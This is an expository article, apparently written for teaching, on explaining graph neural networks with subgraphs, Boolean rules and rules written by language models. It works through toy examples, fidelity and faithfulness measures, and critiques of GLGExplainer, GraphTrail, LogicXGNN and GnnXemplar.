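# Explaining graph neural networks with rules and text written by language models, and checking that the explanations are faithful

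## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one with a rule

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Examples of graphs include papers joined by citations, bank accounts joined by transfers, and atoms joined by chemical bonds. The network learns from labelled examples to sort single nodes or whole graphs into classes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys uses that range from recommendation and fraud detection to drug discovery and weather forecasting. The network stores what it learns in matrices of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it chose a class. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe a trained network's behaviour in a form people can understand. Since 2024, several of these tools have used a large language model to write the description, either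 as a rule or as plain text.

### Nodes, features and message passing

Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as a person's age, an atom's type, or how often a paper uses each word in a vocabulary. In node classification, the network receives one graph with labels on some of its nodes and predicts the class of the others. In graph classification, it receives many graphs and predicts a class for each, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. A graph whose nodes contain text, such as a citation network with paper abstracts, is called a text-attributed graph. An encoder must turn each text into numbers before the GNN can use it.

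Almost all GNNs work by message passing. In each round every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours, condenses them into one summary, and merges that summary with its own numbers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write the round with three functions, where hᵥ stands for the numbers at node v:

new hᵥ = UPDATE( hᵥ, AGG{ MSG(hᵥ, hᵤ) for every neighbour u of v } )

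AGG is usually a sum, mean or maximum because the summary must not depend on the order of the neighbours. All nodes share the same three functions, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size.

A toy citation graph has five papers, A to E, with citations joining A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. Each paper's only feature is the number of times its abstract uses the word "neural". For each paper, a toy network averages the neighbours' counts, averages the result with the paper's own count, and assigns the paper to the class "machine learning" if the new value is 3 or more.

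| Paper | Neighbours | Own count | Neighbours' mean | New value | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 4 | (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 | machine learning |
| B | A, C | 2 | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 | (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 | machine learning |
| C | A, B, D | 6 | (4 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2 | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 | machine learning |
| D | C, E | 0 | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 | other |
| E | D | 2 | 0 | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 | other |

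A real network also multiplies by learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and keeps dozens or hundreds of numbers per node. A node's numbers after the last round are its embedding, and nodes that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that are close together. For graph classification, the network pools all the node embeddings, often by averaging, and classifies the result.

Each round is one layer of the network and extends a node's reach by one hop, a single step along an edge. After one round, the value at D depends only on C, D and E. In the second round, D receives C's new value, which already includes the counts of A and B. Paper A is three hops from E, so even if A used the word a thousand times, the value at E after two rounds would still be (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. In a network of L layers, a node's embedding depends on its L-hop neighbourhood and, in Bahi's words, "nothing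 beyond it". An explanation of one node's class therefore doesn't need to refer to anything outside that neighbourhood.

Averaging over neighbours helps most on graphs with homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, for example, so a paper's neighbours are good evidence of its topic. Averaging can hurt on graphs with the opposite tendency, heterophily. Bahi gives the example of fraudulent accounts that link to legitimate ones for cover. Averaging then erases the signal, and a carelessly designed GNN can do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges. A user would want an explanation to show which of these two patterns the network has learned, since it may have learned the wrong one.

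### Kinds of explanation, and the subgraph as the first answer

A local explanation gives the reasons for one prediction, such as the network classifying paper B as machine learning. A global explanation gives the conditions under which the network assigns any input to a class. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes local methods as relatively mature and global ones as still emerging.

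Explanation methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. Post hoc methods, as *Graph Learning* (2025) defines them, explain a model without modifying it, so they apply to networks that are already trained. Built-in methods make the explanation part of the prediction. Typically the network selects an informative subgraph and predicts from it, although *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) notes that a person may still be unable to interpret the subgraph. Built-in explanations can also be unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks a minimal subgraph that is enough to determine the class can score zero on faithfulness. Such a subgraph may include only one of several causes in the graph. If either of two edges would suffice for the prediction and the explanation includes only one, deleting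 that edge does not change the prediction.

The standard post hoc method on graphs is GNNExplainer. Given a prediction, it looks for a small subgraph, and a few features of the nodes in it, that come close to producing the prediction on their own. Ying and colleagues state the goal as maximising the mutual information between the predicted class Y and the subgraph G with its features X:

MI(Y, (G, X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G, X)

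H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that makes the class prediction least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is impractical because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent with a penalty on their total, and discards the edges whose weights end up low. It selects features in the same way, using a second set of weights.

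For paper B in the toy graph, keeping only the edge to C gives a new value of (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, and keeping only the edge to A gives 3. If a higher value means a more confident prediction, a search limited to one edge would return B–C. Ying and colleagues give the example of a social network in which a GNN predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the subgraph contains a circle of friends who like ball games.

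### Why subgraph pictures fail on large graphs

This works well for molecules, because the highlighted part is often a group of atoms that a chemist knows by name. It works less well for large graphs. In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer on WikiCS, a graph of 11,701 Wikipedia articles on computer science. The explanations averaged 1,931 nodes, or about one in six articles. On Cora, a much smaller citation network, the average was 18. The WikiCS subgraphs reproduced the network's prediction 99% of the time, but this is easy when a subgraph keeps most of the neighbourhood. Random subgraphs of about 995 nodes reproduced the prediction 93% of the time.

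Node features make a class even harder to draw. A node in the Cora graph has 1,433 features and one in Citeseer, another citation network, has 3,703, too many to show at each node of a drawing. With so many features, two neighbourhoods are almost never identical, so there is rarely a recurring picture that could represent a whole class. Even where neighbourhoods do repeat, finding the repeats requires solving subgraph isomorphism, which no known algorithm solves quickly in all cases. Armgaan and colleagues give all of these as reasons to describe a class in words instead.

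The field has moved in that direction in stages. From 2019 onwards, GNNExplainer and its successors produced subgraphs as explanations. GLGExplainer, introduced by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, then produced Boolean rules over subgraph patterns, as GraphTrail and LogicXGNN did later. Researchers began using language models around 2024. He, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models*, used one to help construct altered molecules that would change a network's prediction, and *GraphNarrator* (2024) set out to explain predictions on text-attributed graphs in a paragraph of prose. In 2025, GnnXemplar used a language model to write rules for whole classes. In *GRAFT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the words that matter most to a GNN for a class and writes a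 rule of two or three sentences. Other work still does without language models. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules with decision trees, partly because subgraphs include redundant detail about individual nodes.

### Predicates and rules

A rule starts from predicates, yes-or-no conditions on a node or a graph. Armgaan and colleagues give examples of three sorts: a feature ("age above 30"), local structure ("at least three neighbours") and the make-up of the neighbourhood ("more than 60% of direct neighbours belong to a given class"). A Boolean rule joins predicates with AND, OR and NOT and returns true or false. Many explainers write their rules in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs, in which each AND describes one way of belonging to the class. For the toy network one such rule is:

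machine learning IF (own count ≥ 6) OR (own count ≥ 2 AND neighbours' mean ≥ 4)

Paper C qualifies regardless of its neighbours because it uses the word 6 times. A and B qualify because they use the word at least twice and their neighbours use it often. D fails because it never uses the word, and E fails because its only neighbour never uses it. The rule's results match the network's on all five papers.

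Rules for graph classification have the same form, with predicates about what a graph contains. In a small worked example, *LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours, and to class 0 otherwise.

### Fidelity, accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

The basic measure of a rule is its fidelity, the share of cases in which the rule's output equals the model's prediction:

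fidelity = (cases where rule and model agree) / (all cases)

Accuracy compares predictions with the true labels, which this measure does not use. Suppose that A, B, C and D are really machine-learning papers and E is not. The toy network is then wrong about D, and its accuracy is 4/5. The table compares the network with three rules: the count rule above, "has at least two neighbours", and "lies on a triangle of citations".

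| Paper | True label | Network | Count rule | Two neighbours | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| E | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fidelity | | | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The rule "has at least two neighbours" describes the papers perfectly, since it matches every true label. But it fails to explain the network's output on D, the only paper the network gets wrong and the one that someone looking for the network's faults would most want to understand.

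The same gap occurs with trained networks. Azzolin and colleagues built artificial graphs containing houses, grids and wheels, and assigned graphs with all three shapes to class 0. Their GNN misclassified every such graph in the training data, and the formula they extracted matched the network by putting the combination in class 1. Rules can also describe a mediocre network well. On Amazon-ratings, a graph of products that customers buy together, the GNN that Armgaan and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 46%, and their rules reached a fidelity of 0.82. On Citeseer the figures were 66% and 0.92. Accuracy and fidelity are not strictly comparable here, because the network chooses among five or six classes while each rule gives a yes or no for a single class.

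An explanation with high fidelity may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually relies on. The triangle rule has a fidelity of 5/5, yet the toy network cannot detect triangles. Its value for A depends on the counts at A, B and C, and removing the edge between B and C would not change it. If every count is set to zero, the network puts all five papers in "other", while the triangle rule still returns true for A, B and C. The count rule is more reliable. Whenever it returns true, the paper's own count and its neighbours' mean add up to at least 6, which is exactly what the network requires, so the network gives the same answer on any graph. The rule misses some cases, such as a paper with a count of 5 whose neighbours average 1.

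Baghershahi and colleagues object to language-model explanations that draw only on a GNN's inputs and predictions. Such an explanation would stay the same if the GNN were replaced by any other function that computes the same predictions in a different way.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from faithfulness using the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training makes the output persuasive but doesn't guarantee that it describes the model. The paper calls it dangerous to conflate the two, and suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. A language model could easily write that the toy network "recognises papers in a tight cluster of mutual citations". Most readers would accept that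 sentence, although it only restates the triangle rule in better prose.

Anyone can check whether an explanation of the toy network is faithful by reading the network's formula, but nobody can do this for a trained GNN, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the same difficulty in language models, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

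## Extracting Boolean rules without a language model

Most programs that extract a Boolean rule from a trained GNN work in two stages. They first build a vocabulary of predicates, usually small subgraphs that a graph either contains or lacks. They then search for a formula over those predicates that reproduces the network's predictions. GLGExplainer (2022), GraphTrail (2024) and LogicXGNN (Geng et al., ICLR 2026) all work this way and differ mainly in where they get the vocabulary.

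All three mainly target graph classification and are usually tested on molecules. The Mutagenicity dataset labels 4,337 molecules by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Chemists already associate certain groups of atoms, such as the nitro group (NO₂), with mutations, so they can compare an extracted rule with what they know. Another common test is BAMultiShapes, the set of artificial graphs with houses, grids and wheels, in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes.

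### Clustering local explanations

GLGExplainer builds its vocabulary from local explanations. Azzolin and colleagues ran PGExplainer on every graph in the dataset. PGExplainer trains a neural network to give each edge an importance weight. They dropped the edges with low weights and treated each connected piece that remained as one local explanation. A molecule in which two separate groups of atoms matter would yield two local explanations.

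A second, smaller GNN turns each piece into a list of ten numbers. The program places a fixed number of prototypes among these lists. Prototypes are points that move during training until each one sits in a cluster of pieces. The program assigns every piece to its nearest prototype, and the resulting clusters are the concepts. Each graph then becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every concept that contains at least one of the graph's pieces.

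Finally, a small neural network learns to predict the GNN's class from these rows, and the program reads the formula off its truth table. With two concepts, P and Q, suppose that the network predicts "mutagenic" for the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each row becomes an AND, and joining them with OR gives:

mutagenic IF (P AND NOT Q) OR (P AND Q)

This simplifies to P. GLGExplainer produced a formula of this form on the Mutagenicity dataset, where P was a cluster of nitro groups and Q contained everything else. To display a formula, it replaces each concept with the piece closest to that concept's prototype.

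Azzolin and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.81 on Mutagenicity and 0.96 on BAMultiShapes, but these figures are for the small neural network at the end of the process, not the formula that a user reads. The formula's own scores (0.79 and 0.96) are only against the true labels, so no figure measures its agreement with the GNN. That agreement can be much lower than the small network's. When Azzolin and colleagues removed the step that forces each piece into a single cluster, the small network still matched the GNN well, but its formulas did not.

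### Ranking computation trees

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues object in *GRAPHTRAIL* that a local explainer misses patterns that run through the whole dataset because it looks at one graph at a time. GraphTrail takes its candidates from message passing. In the toy citation graph of the previous section, a two-layer network computes D's embedding from a tree, called D's computation tree. D is at the top, its neighbours C and E are below it, and their neighbours are at the bottom (A, B and D under C, and D again under E). Two nodes with identical trees always get identical embeddings, so the trees contain everything the network can use. A dataset has at most as many distinct trees as nodes, but it can have exponentially many subgraphs.

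GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's result among its players. For tree i, with m distinct trees in all, the value is:

ψᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of trees that leaves out i. V(S) measures how well the GNN predicts the true classes when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in S. Suppose there are two trees, and V is −0.7 with neither, −0.3 with the first, −0.6 with the second and −0.1 with both. The first tree raises V by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second raises V by 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15.

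The number of sets doubles with every extra tree, so GraphTrail estimates the values from a sample. Fidelity on Mutagenicity was 0.72 with the top-ranked trees as concepts, compared with 0.55 with randomly chosen trees.

The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits data. GraphTrail starts with random formulas over the top trees, using AND, OR, NOT and exclusive or. It scores each formula by how often it disagrees with the GNN, plus a penalty for length, and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best ones. For most datasets, fidelity levels off at about 50 trees. On Mutagenicity, the final rule included six of eight groups of atoms that together identify 75% of the mutagens in the dataset, though two of the six appeared only as partial structures.

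Armgaan and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.62 for GLGExplainer on Mutagenicity and 0.48 on BAMultiShapes, far below the original figures. They suspect that the original Mutagenicity result was inflated because the PGExplainer code trained only on molecules that contain NO₂ or NH₂ groups, which would have steered the explanations towards the expected answer. Geng and colleagues obtained similarly low scores. They report that GLGExplainer's developers had trouble reproducing their own results consistently and blamed randomness in training.

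### Combining shapes with thresholds

LogicXGNN describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by a few yes-or-no facts about its embedding. It encodes the shape, ignoring node features, as a Weisfeiler–Lehman hash, a short code that is always the same for neighbourhoods of the same shape. To get the yes-or-no facts, it fits a decision tree that predicts the GNN's class from the embeddings of whole graphs. The tree's splits give a few positions in the embedding and a threshold for each. LogicXGNN applies the same thresholds to every node, recording a 1 where the node's value reaches the threshold and a 0 otherwise. A predicate is one combination of code and bits, and a graph satisfies it if any of its nodes has that combination.

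Geng and colleagues work through an example with five small graphs in two classes. Each node has a type, such as A or B, and a degree (its number of neighbours). A one-layer GNN gives each node two numbers and classifies all five graphs correctly. The decision tree needs only one of the two numbers, which it splits at a threshold of 0.18, so each node gets a shape code and a single bit. The five graphs contain six combinations of code and bit, which become the predicates p1 to p6. The predicates p1 and p2 share the code for a node with one neighbour and differ only in the bit.

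LogicXGNN next records which predicates each graph satisfies. The first graph satisfies p1, p2 and p4 and no others, so its row is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A second decision tree learns to predict the class from these rows, and here it needs only one question:

class 1 IF p3, otherwise class 0

So far p3 is just the code "d255lh" and a 1, which no reader could interpret. The final step, grounding, ties it to something visible in the graphs. Where several predicates share a shape, LogicXGNN lists the features of the nodes in that shape in a fixed order and fits another decision tree to tell the predicates apart. Node 1 gives the list (1, A, 3, B), because it has degree 1 and type A and its neighbour has degree 3 and type B. The tree finds that the central node has type A under p1 and type B under p2. No other predicate shares p3's shape, which is a node with two edges, so the shape alone identifies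 it. The rule becomes:

class 1 IF some node has exactly two neighbours, otherwise class 0

This rule matches the GNN on all five graphs, but it simplifies what the GNN does. The network averages its nodes' values and, according to the first decision tree, compares the average with 0.18. Suppose it predicts class 1 when the average is above 0.18. In a new graph of ten nodes, one node has two neighbours and a value of 0.5, while the other nine each have a value of 0.1 and some other number of neighbours. The average is 0.14, so the network would predict class 0, while the rule gives class 1.

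GraphTrail's rules have the same weakness, as its developers acknowledge. They record whether a pattern is present but not how often it occurs. Counts can matter in chemistry. For example, Azzolin and colleagues note that molecules with at least three fused rings are generally more mutagenic than those with fewer. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces rules that include counts, such as "at least two rings". But its system, SymGraph, learns from the data and replaces a GNN, so it cannot explain one already in use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues now argue that post hoc explanations "inherently lack faithfulness", a criticism that would also apply to LogicXGNN, which has the same lead author.

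On real molecules, the grounding rules are more detailed. LogicXGNN groups atoms or bonds that could swap places without changing the shape, and sets conditions on each group. One predicate from BBBP, a dataset about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, holds in either of two cases. In the first, a certain group of atoms includes exactly one oxygen, and a certain group of bonds includes at least one between carbon and oxygen. In the second, the atoms include no oxygen, and the bonds include at least two between carbon and oxygen and none between carbon and nitrogen. A chemist can check this predicate against any molecule with some work, and a full rule combines several such predicates.

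All three methods also favour, to some extent, the graphs that the GNN classifies correctly. GraphTrail's Shapley values are higher for trees that help the GNN predict the true class, so a tree that causes mistakes may never enter the vocabulary. LogicXGNN builds its rows only from training graphs that the GNN classifies correctly. An early version of GLGExplainer discarded the graphs that the GNN misclassified, and Azzolin and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.85 for it on Mutagenicity, against 0.81 for the later version that kept them. The early version's formula for BAMultiShapes left out the graphs with all three shapes, which the GNN misclassifies. Anyone using an extracted rule to look for a network's faults should therefore check which graphs were used to build it.

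### Class expressions

In some graphs, the nodes and edges have named types, which a rule can use directly. In *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Köhler and Heindorf (2024) write such rules as class expressions, which are formulas from a branch of logic that defines classes of objects. For example, the expression B ⊓ ∃to.A covers every node of type B that has a link to a node of type A. Their program starts with 10,000 random expressions. It then extends each one at random and keeps the best 10,000, repeating these two steps ten times. On an artificial graph, it found an expression with a fidelity of 0.97. When the program instead searched for expressions that gave the highest GNN scores, the three best had fidelities of only 0.50 or 0.51.

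The implemented logic has AND and "has a link to", but no OR, NOT or counting, so it cannot express one of the paper's own examples, an account that sends money to at least two accounts, business or personal, each of which pays a known criminal.

### The grounding problem

Class expressions refer to things a reader can find in the graph. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail instead fit their formulas to abstract concepts, then choose a subgraph to represent each concept. Close agreement between a formula and the network is therefore only weak evidence that the subgraphs shown to the user are faithful.

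GLGExplainer can put different kinds of subgraphs in the same cluster. Armgaan and colleagues drew five subgraphs at random from one cluster on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, and found four different kinds, so no single subgraph could represent the cluster. They also tested GLGExplainer's formulas as a reader would use them, by checking whether the displayed subgraphs occur in each graph. Its fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.48 to 0.00 on BAMultiShapes.

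GraphTrail had a different fault, which Geng and colleagues traced to a function that assigns atom types to the nodes of a displayed subgraph. The function matches two lists of nodes by position, although their order can differ, and a comment in the code already marks it as "Incorrect". The resulting pictures can show chemically impossible structures, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring. GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the problem and told Geng and colleagues that it does not affect fidelity. This is true of their fidelity score, but only because the score is calculated from computation trees and not from the pictures, so it cannot be used to detect a wrong picture.

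Correcting the function would not entirely solve the problem, because different neighbourhoods can have the same computation tree. If all nodes have the same features, a node in a triangle has the same tree as a node in a hexagon, since each has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on at every depth. GraphTrail displays the neighbourhood that most often produces the tree. Armgaan and colleagues describe a dilemma between showing trees, which are faithful to the network's computation but hard to read, and showing subgraphs, which are readable but less faithful.

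### Data-grounded fidelity

Geng and colleagues propose a score that uses only what the user sees. Data-grounded fidelity tests whether the displayed subgraphs occur in each test graph, applies the rule and compares the result with the GNN's prediction:

data-grounded fidelity = (total weight of graphs where rule and GNN agree) / (total weight of all graphs)

A graph's weight depends on the class the GNN gives it, so that large classes don't outweigh small ones. Each class can have its own rule. If no rule returns true for a graph, or more than one does, the result is ambiguous and counts as a disagreement.

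The table gives Geng and colleagues' results as percentages, averaged over three runs. "Concepts" is the older kind of fidelity and "grounded" is the newer. NCI1 labels molecules by their activity against cancer. In IMDB, each graph represents a film and links actors who appear together.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
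|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

Conflicting rules greatly reduce GLGExplainer's score. On Mutagenicity, a subgraph in one class's rule is part of a larger subgraph in the other class's rule. A molecule that contains the larger subgraph contains both, so both rules can return true, and the molecule then counts as an error. LogicXGNN cannot produce such conflicts because its decision tree assigns each graph to exactly one class. GLGExplainer scored zero on IMDB because its subgraphs matched none of the real graphs.

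GraphTrail's 50.0% on BBBP overstates how well its rule matches the GNN. GraphTrail writes a rule for only one class and assigns every graph that fails the rule to the other. On BBBP, none of its subgraphs occurs in any real molecule, so the rule is never true and every molecule goes to class 0. If the GNN puts 25 of 100 test molecules in class 0 and 75 in class 1, the rule agrees with it on only 25. But if the two classes are weighted equally, the score is 50%, the average of 100% on class 0 and 0% on class 1. GraphTrail scored exactly 50.00% in all three runs. Under a strict reading of the definition, it would have scored zero, because a graph for which no rule is true counts as an error. Geng and colleagues evidently counted a false result from a one-class rule as a prediction of the other class.

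A rule that always gives the same answer would also score 50% under equal weighting, so scores near 50% mean little. This affects LogicXGNN's results on larger datasets, where the other two methods failed to finish within 12 hours. LogicXGNN reached 87.4% on a set of 203,088 Reddit discussions, but only 65.0% on networks of GitHub developers and 59.7% on networks around Twitch users. The individual Twitch runs recorded in the paper average even lower, at 56.8%.

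Geng and colleagues devised this score and also built LogicXGNN, the method that does best on it, and several of their choices favour LogicXGNN. For GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, a predicate is true only if the displayed subgraph occurs in the graph. For LogicXGNN, it is also true if the graph satisfies the grounding rule, which covers many more cases than a single subgraph. They reported LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths but ran the other two methods with default settings. GraphTrail's coding error, which is fixable, also affects its grounded scores. However, they consulted the developers of both other methods, and their concept scores for GraphTrail are close to the original ones. The drop from concept to grounded scores also agrees with what GraphTrail's developers had found for GLGExplainer two years earlier. The grounding problem is therefore well established, but the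 size of LogicXGNN's lead is less certain.

The paper's claim that LogicXGNN is 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods also needs correcting. The range is about right for GraphTrail, which took more than five hours on Mutagenicity, compared with ten minutes for LogicXGNN. But GLGExplainer took only twelve minutes on the same dataset.

### Coverage, stability and validity

Geng and colleagues add three measures of how useful a rule is to its reader. Validity is the share of displayed subgraphs that occur as real fragments of molecules in the dataset. Coverage is the share of a class that the rule still classifies correctly after all invalid subgraphs are removed. Stability is the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs, divided by the largest number of subgraphs in any one run.

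| Measure (%) | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, Mutagenicity | 100.0 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Validity, BBBP | no rules | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity class 0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 80.1 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity class 1 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| Coverage, BBBP class 0 | no rules | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Coverage, BBBP class 1 | no rules | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Stability, Mutagenicity | 40.0 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
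| Stability, BBBP | no rules | 20.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's introduction states that "not a single explanation subgraph is chemically valid" for GraphTrail on Mutagenicity, but the table shows that some are. The introduction is probably describing a picture of a simplified rule with three concepts, while the table uses GraphTrail's default settings and is the better guide to the method. The claim that no subgraph is valid holds only for BBBP. The introduction also gives GraphTrail's fidelity "in its concept space" as 66%, but this is the grounded score, and the concept score is 73.9%.

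LogicXGNN covers the two BBBP classes unevenly, with fewer than half of the molecules covered in class 0. All its subgraphs are valid, so none need removing, and coverage should equal its success rate for each class. The two rates average 73.0%, well below its fidelity of 85.3%. Counting the larger class about three times as much as the smaller one would explain the gap, but GraphTrail's score of exactly 50% suggests equal weights. The paper doesn't give the weights, and coverage may group the molecules by true class rather than by the GNN's prediction, so the cause of the gap is unclear. LogicXGNN's lead on BBBP could be smaller than it appears.

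Stability is also hard to interpret. Each run trained a new GNN as well as a new explainer. Two networks trained from different starting points may rely on different patterns, in which case a faithful explainer should give different rules. The low figures for GraphTrail and GLGExplainer could reflect unreliable methods, real differences between networks, or both.

### Where these methods work and where they fail

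Rule extraction works best on small graphs whose nodes have a few discrete labels. Molecules are the clearest case, because the same arrangements of atoms recur across thousands of graphs and chemists have named many of them. LogicXGNN also recovers the full true rule on BAMultiShapes, though it needs a decision tree ten levels deep.

Even there, the output can be hard to read. LogicXGNN's rule for class 0 of BBBP has six clauses, although it comes from a tree only three levels deep. In two pairs, the clauses differ only in whether one predicate is true or false, so merging each pair would leave four clauses. On IMDB, a single clause joins ten predicates, each standing for a shape the reader has to look up. These methods don't name predicates or describe them in sentences.

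Continuous features are a more serious problem. GraphTrail treats two computation trees as the same concept only if their features match exactly, which would almost never happen with prices or sensor readings. LogicXGNN avoids this by ignoring features when it compares shapes, then setting thresholds on the features later. Geng and colleagues demonstrate this on molecules whose features they replaced with random numbers. One resulting condition requires the average of feature 0 over a group of atoms to exceed 0.94. Such a condition could be useful if feature 0 were a person's age, but it wouldn't explain anything if feature 0 were one of several hundred unnamed numbers from a text encoder.

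Large graphs are also harder to explain, because a node's neighbourhood grows with the graph and its exact shape becomes less likely to recur. LogicXGNN's memory use reached 85 gigabytes on the Github networks, the largest of which has 957 nodes. Explanation is harder still when the model classifies the nodes of one large graph. Armgaan and colleagues found that GLGExplainer sometimes returned no formula for this task. For the same task, LogicXGNN uses OR to join all the predicates associated with a class, so a class whose nodes have many different neighbourhood shapes gets a very long rule. Cavalcante and Rocha argue that a rule-based explainer should match its model with a set of rules small enough to inspect.

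## Having a language model write and revise rules for a whole class

GnnXemplar explains GNNs that classify the nodes of one large graph, the task where these methods do worst. Armgaan and colleagues presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It groups nodes whose embeddings are close together, since the GNN treats such nodes alike, rather than searching for subgraphs that recur exactly. A language model then writes a rule for each group as a short Python function, so a program can run the rule on any node and count how often its output matches the GNN's. The language model receives a list of the errors and revises the rule.

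### Choosing the exemplars

Each group forms around an exemplar, a node that represents many others. The idea comes from a theory in psychology that people classify a new object by comparing it with typical category members they remember.

For every training node, GnnXemplar lists the k nodes with the closest embeddings among the training nodes that the GNN puts in the same class. It then reads these lists in reverse. A node's reverse k-nearest neighbours are all the nodes that have it on their lists, and its representative power is their share of the class:

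Π(v) = (nodes that have v on their lists) / (training nodes that the GNN puts in v's class)

Suppose a class has six nodes, each embedding is a single number, and k is 1.

| Node | Embedding | Closest node | Nodes that list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | V | V |
| V | 2 | U | U, W |
| W | 3.5 | V | none |
| X | 10 | Y | Y |
| Y | 11 | X | X, Z |
| Z | 12.5 | Y | none |

V and Y each have a representative power of 2/6. W's list includes V, but V's list includes U instead of W because U is closer. Outlying nodes such as W and Z therefore represent no other nodes, while nodes near the middle of a cluster have high representative power.

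GnnXemplar adds exemplars one at a time, always choosing the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered. Choosing the nodes with the highest scores would often produce near-duplicates, because two neighbours in a dense cluster appear on mostly the same lists. Here GnnXemplar would choose V, then Y, which together cover U, W, X and Z, or 67% of the class.

Finding the best set of exemplars is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. The one-at-a-time method is guaranteed to cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size covers. If the best set has b exemplars, each step closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap in coverage, so after b steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/b)ᵇ of its original size, which is less than 1/e.

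In their experiments, Armgaan and colleagues set k to 5 and added exemplars until these covered 95% of the nodes, instead of fixing the number of exemplars in advance. By the same argument, if b exemplars could cover every node, the method needs at most about 3b to reach 95%, because e⁻³ is just under 0.05. The number of exemplars matters to the reader because each one adds a clause to the rule.

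Comparing every pair of embeddings takes time that grows with the square of the number of nodes. GnnXemplar can therefore make lists for only a random sample of z nodes. Armgaan and colleagues prove that the estimate of a node's representative power is within θ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

z ≥ ln(2/δ) × (2 + θ) / θ²

With θ and δ both at 0.05, this gives 3,025 nodes regardless of the graph's size. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the error it allows can exceed the quantity being estimated. In a class of 1,000 training nodes with k at 5, the average representative power is 0.005, a tenth of the allowed error. The experiments are better evidence that sampling works. With lists for only 5–10% of the nodes, fidelity was 0.75–0.78 on WikiCS and 0.86–0.92 on a graph called Questions, at or near the best scores on both. Using every node on WikiCS took 690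 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a small sample.

### What the language model sees

For each exemplar, GnnXemplar draws 50 positive nodes from the exemplar's reverse neighbours and 50 negative nodes from outside them. It uses 60% of these nodes for writing the rule and keeps the other 40% for validation. The language model never sees the graph. It sees a summary of each node with three parts:

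- the node's own features;
- for each hop, the share of nodes that the GNN puts in each class;
- for each hop and each feature, the average difference between the nodes at that hop and the exemplar.

The summary covers only as many hops as the GNN has layers, because the GNN cannot use information from farther away. The class shares can show whether the GNN relies on homophily, although they come from the GNN's own predictions. The differences hint at which features matter. If the positive and negative nodes are equally far from the exemplar on some feature, that feature probably has little effect on the embedding.

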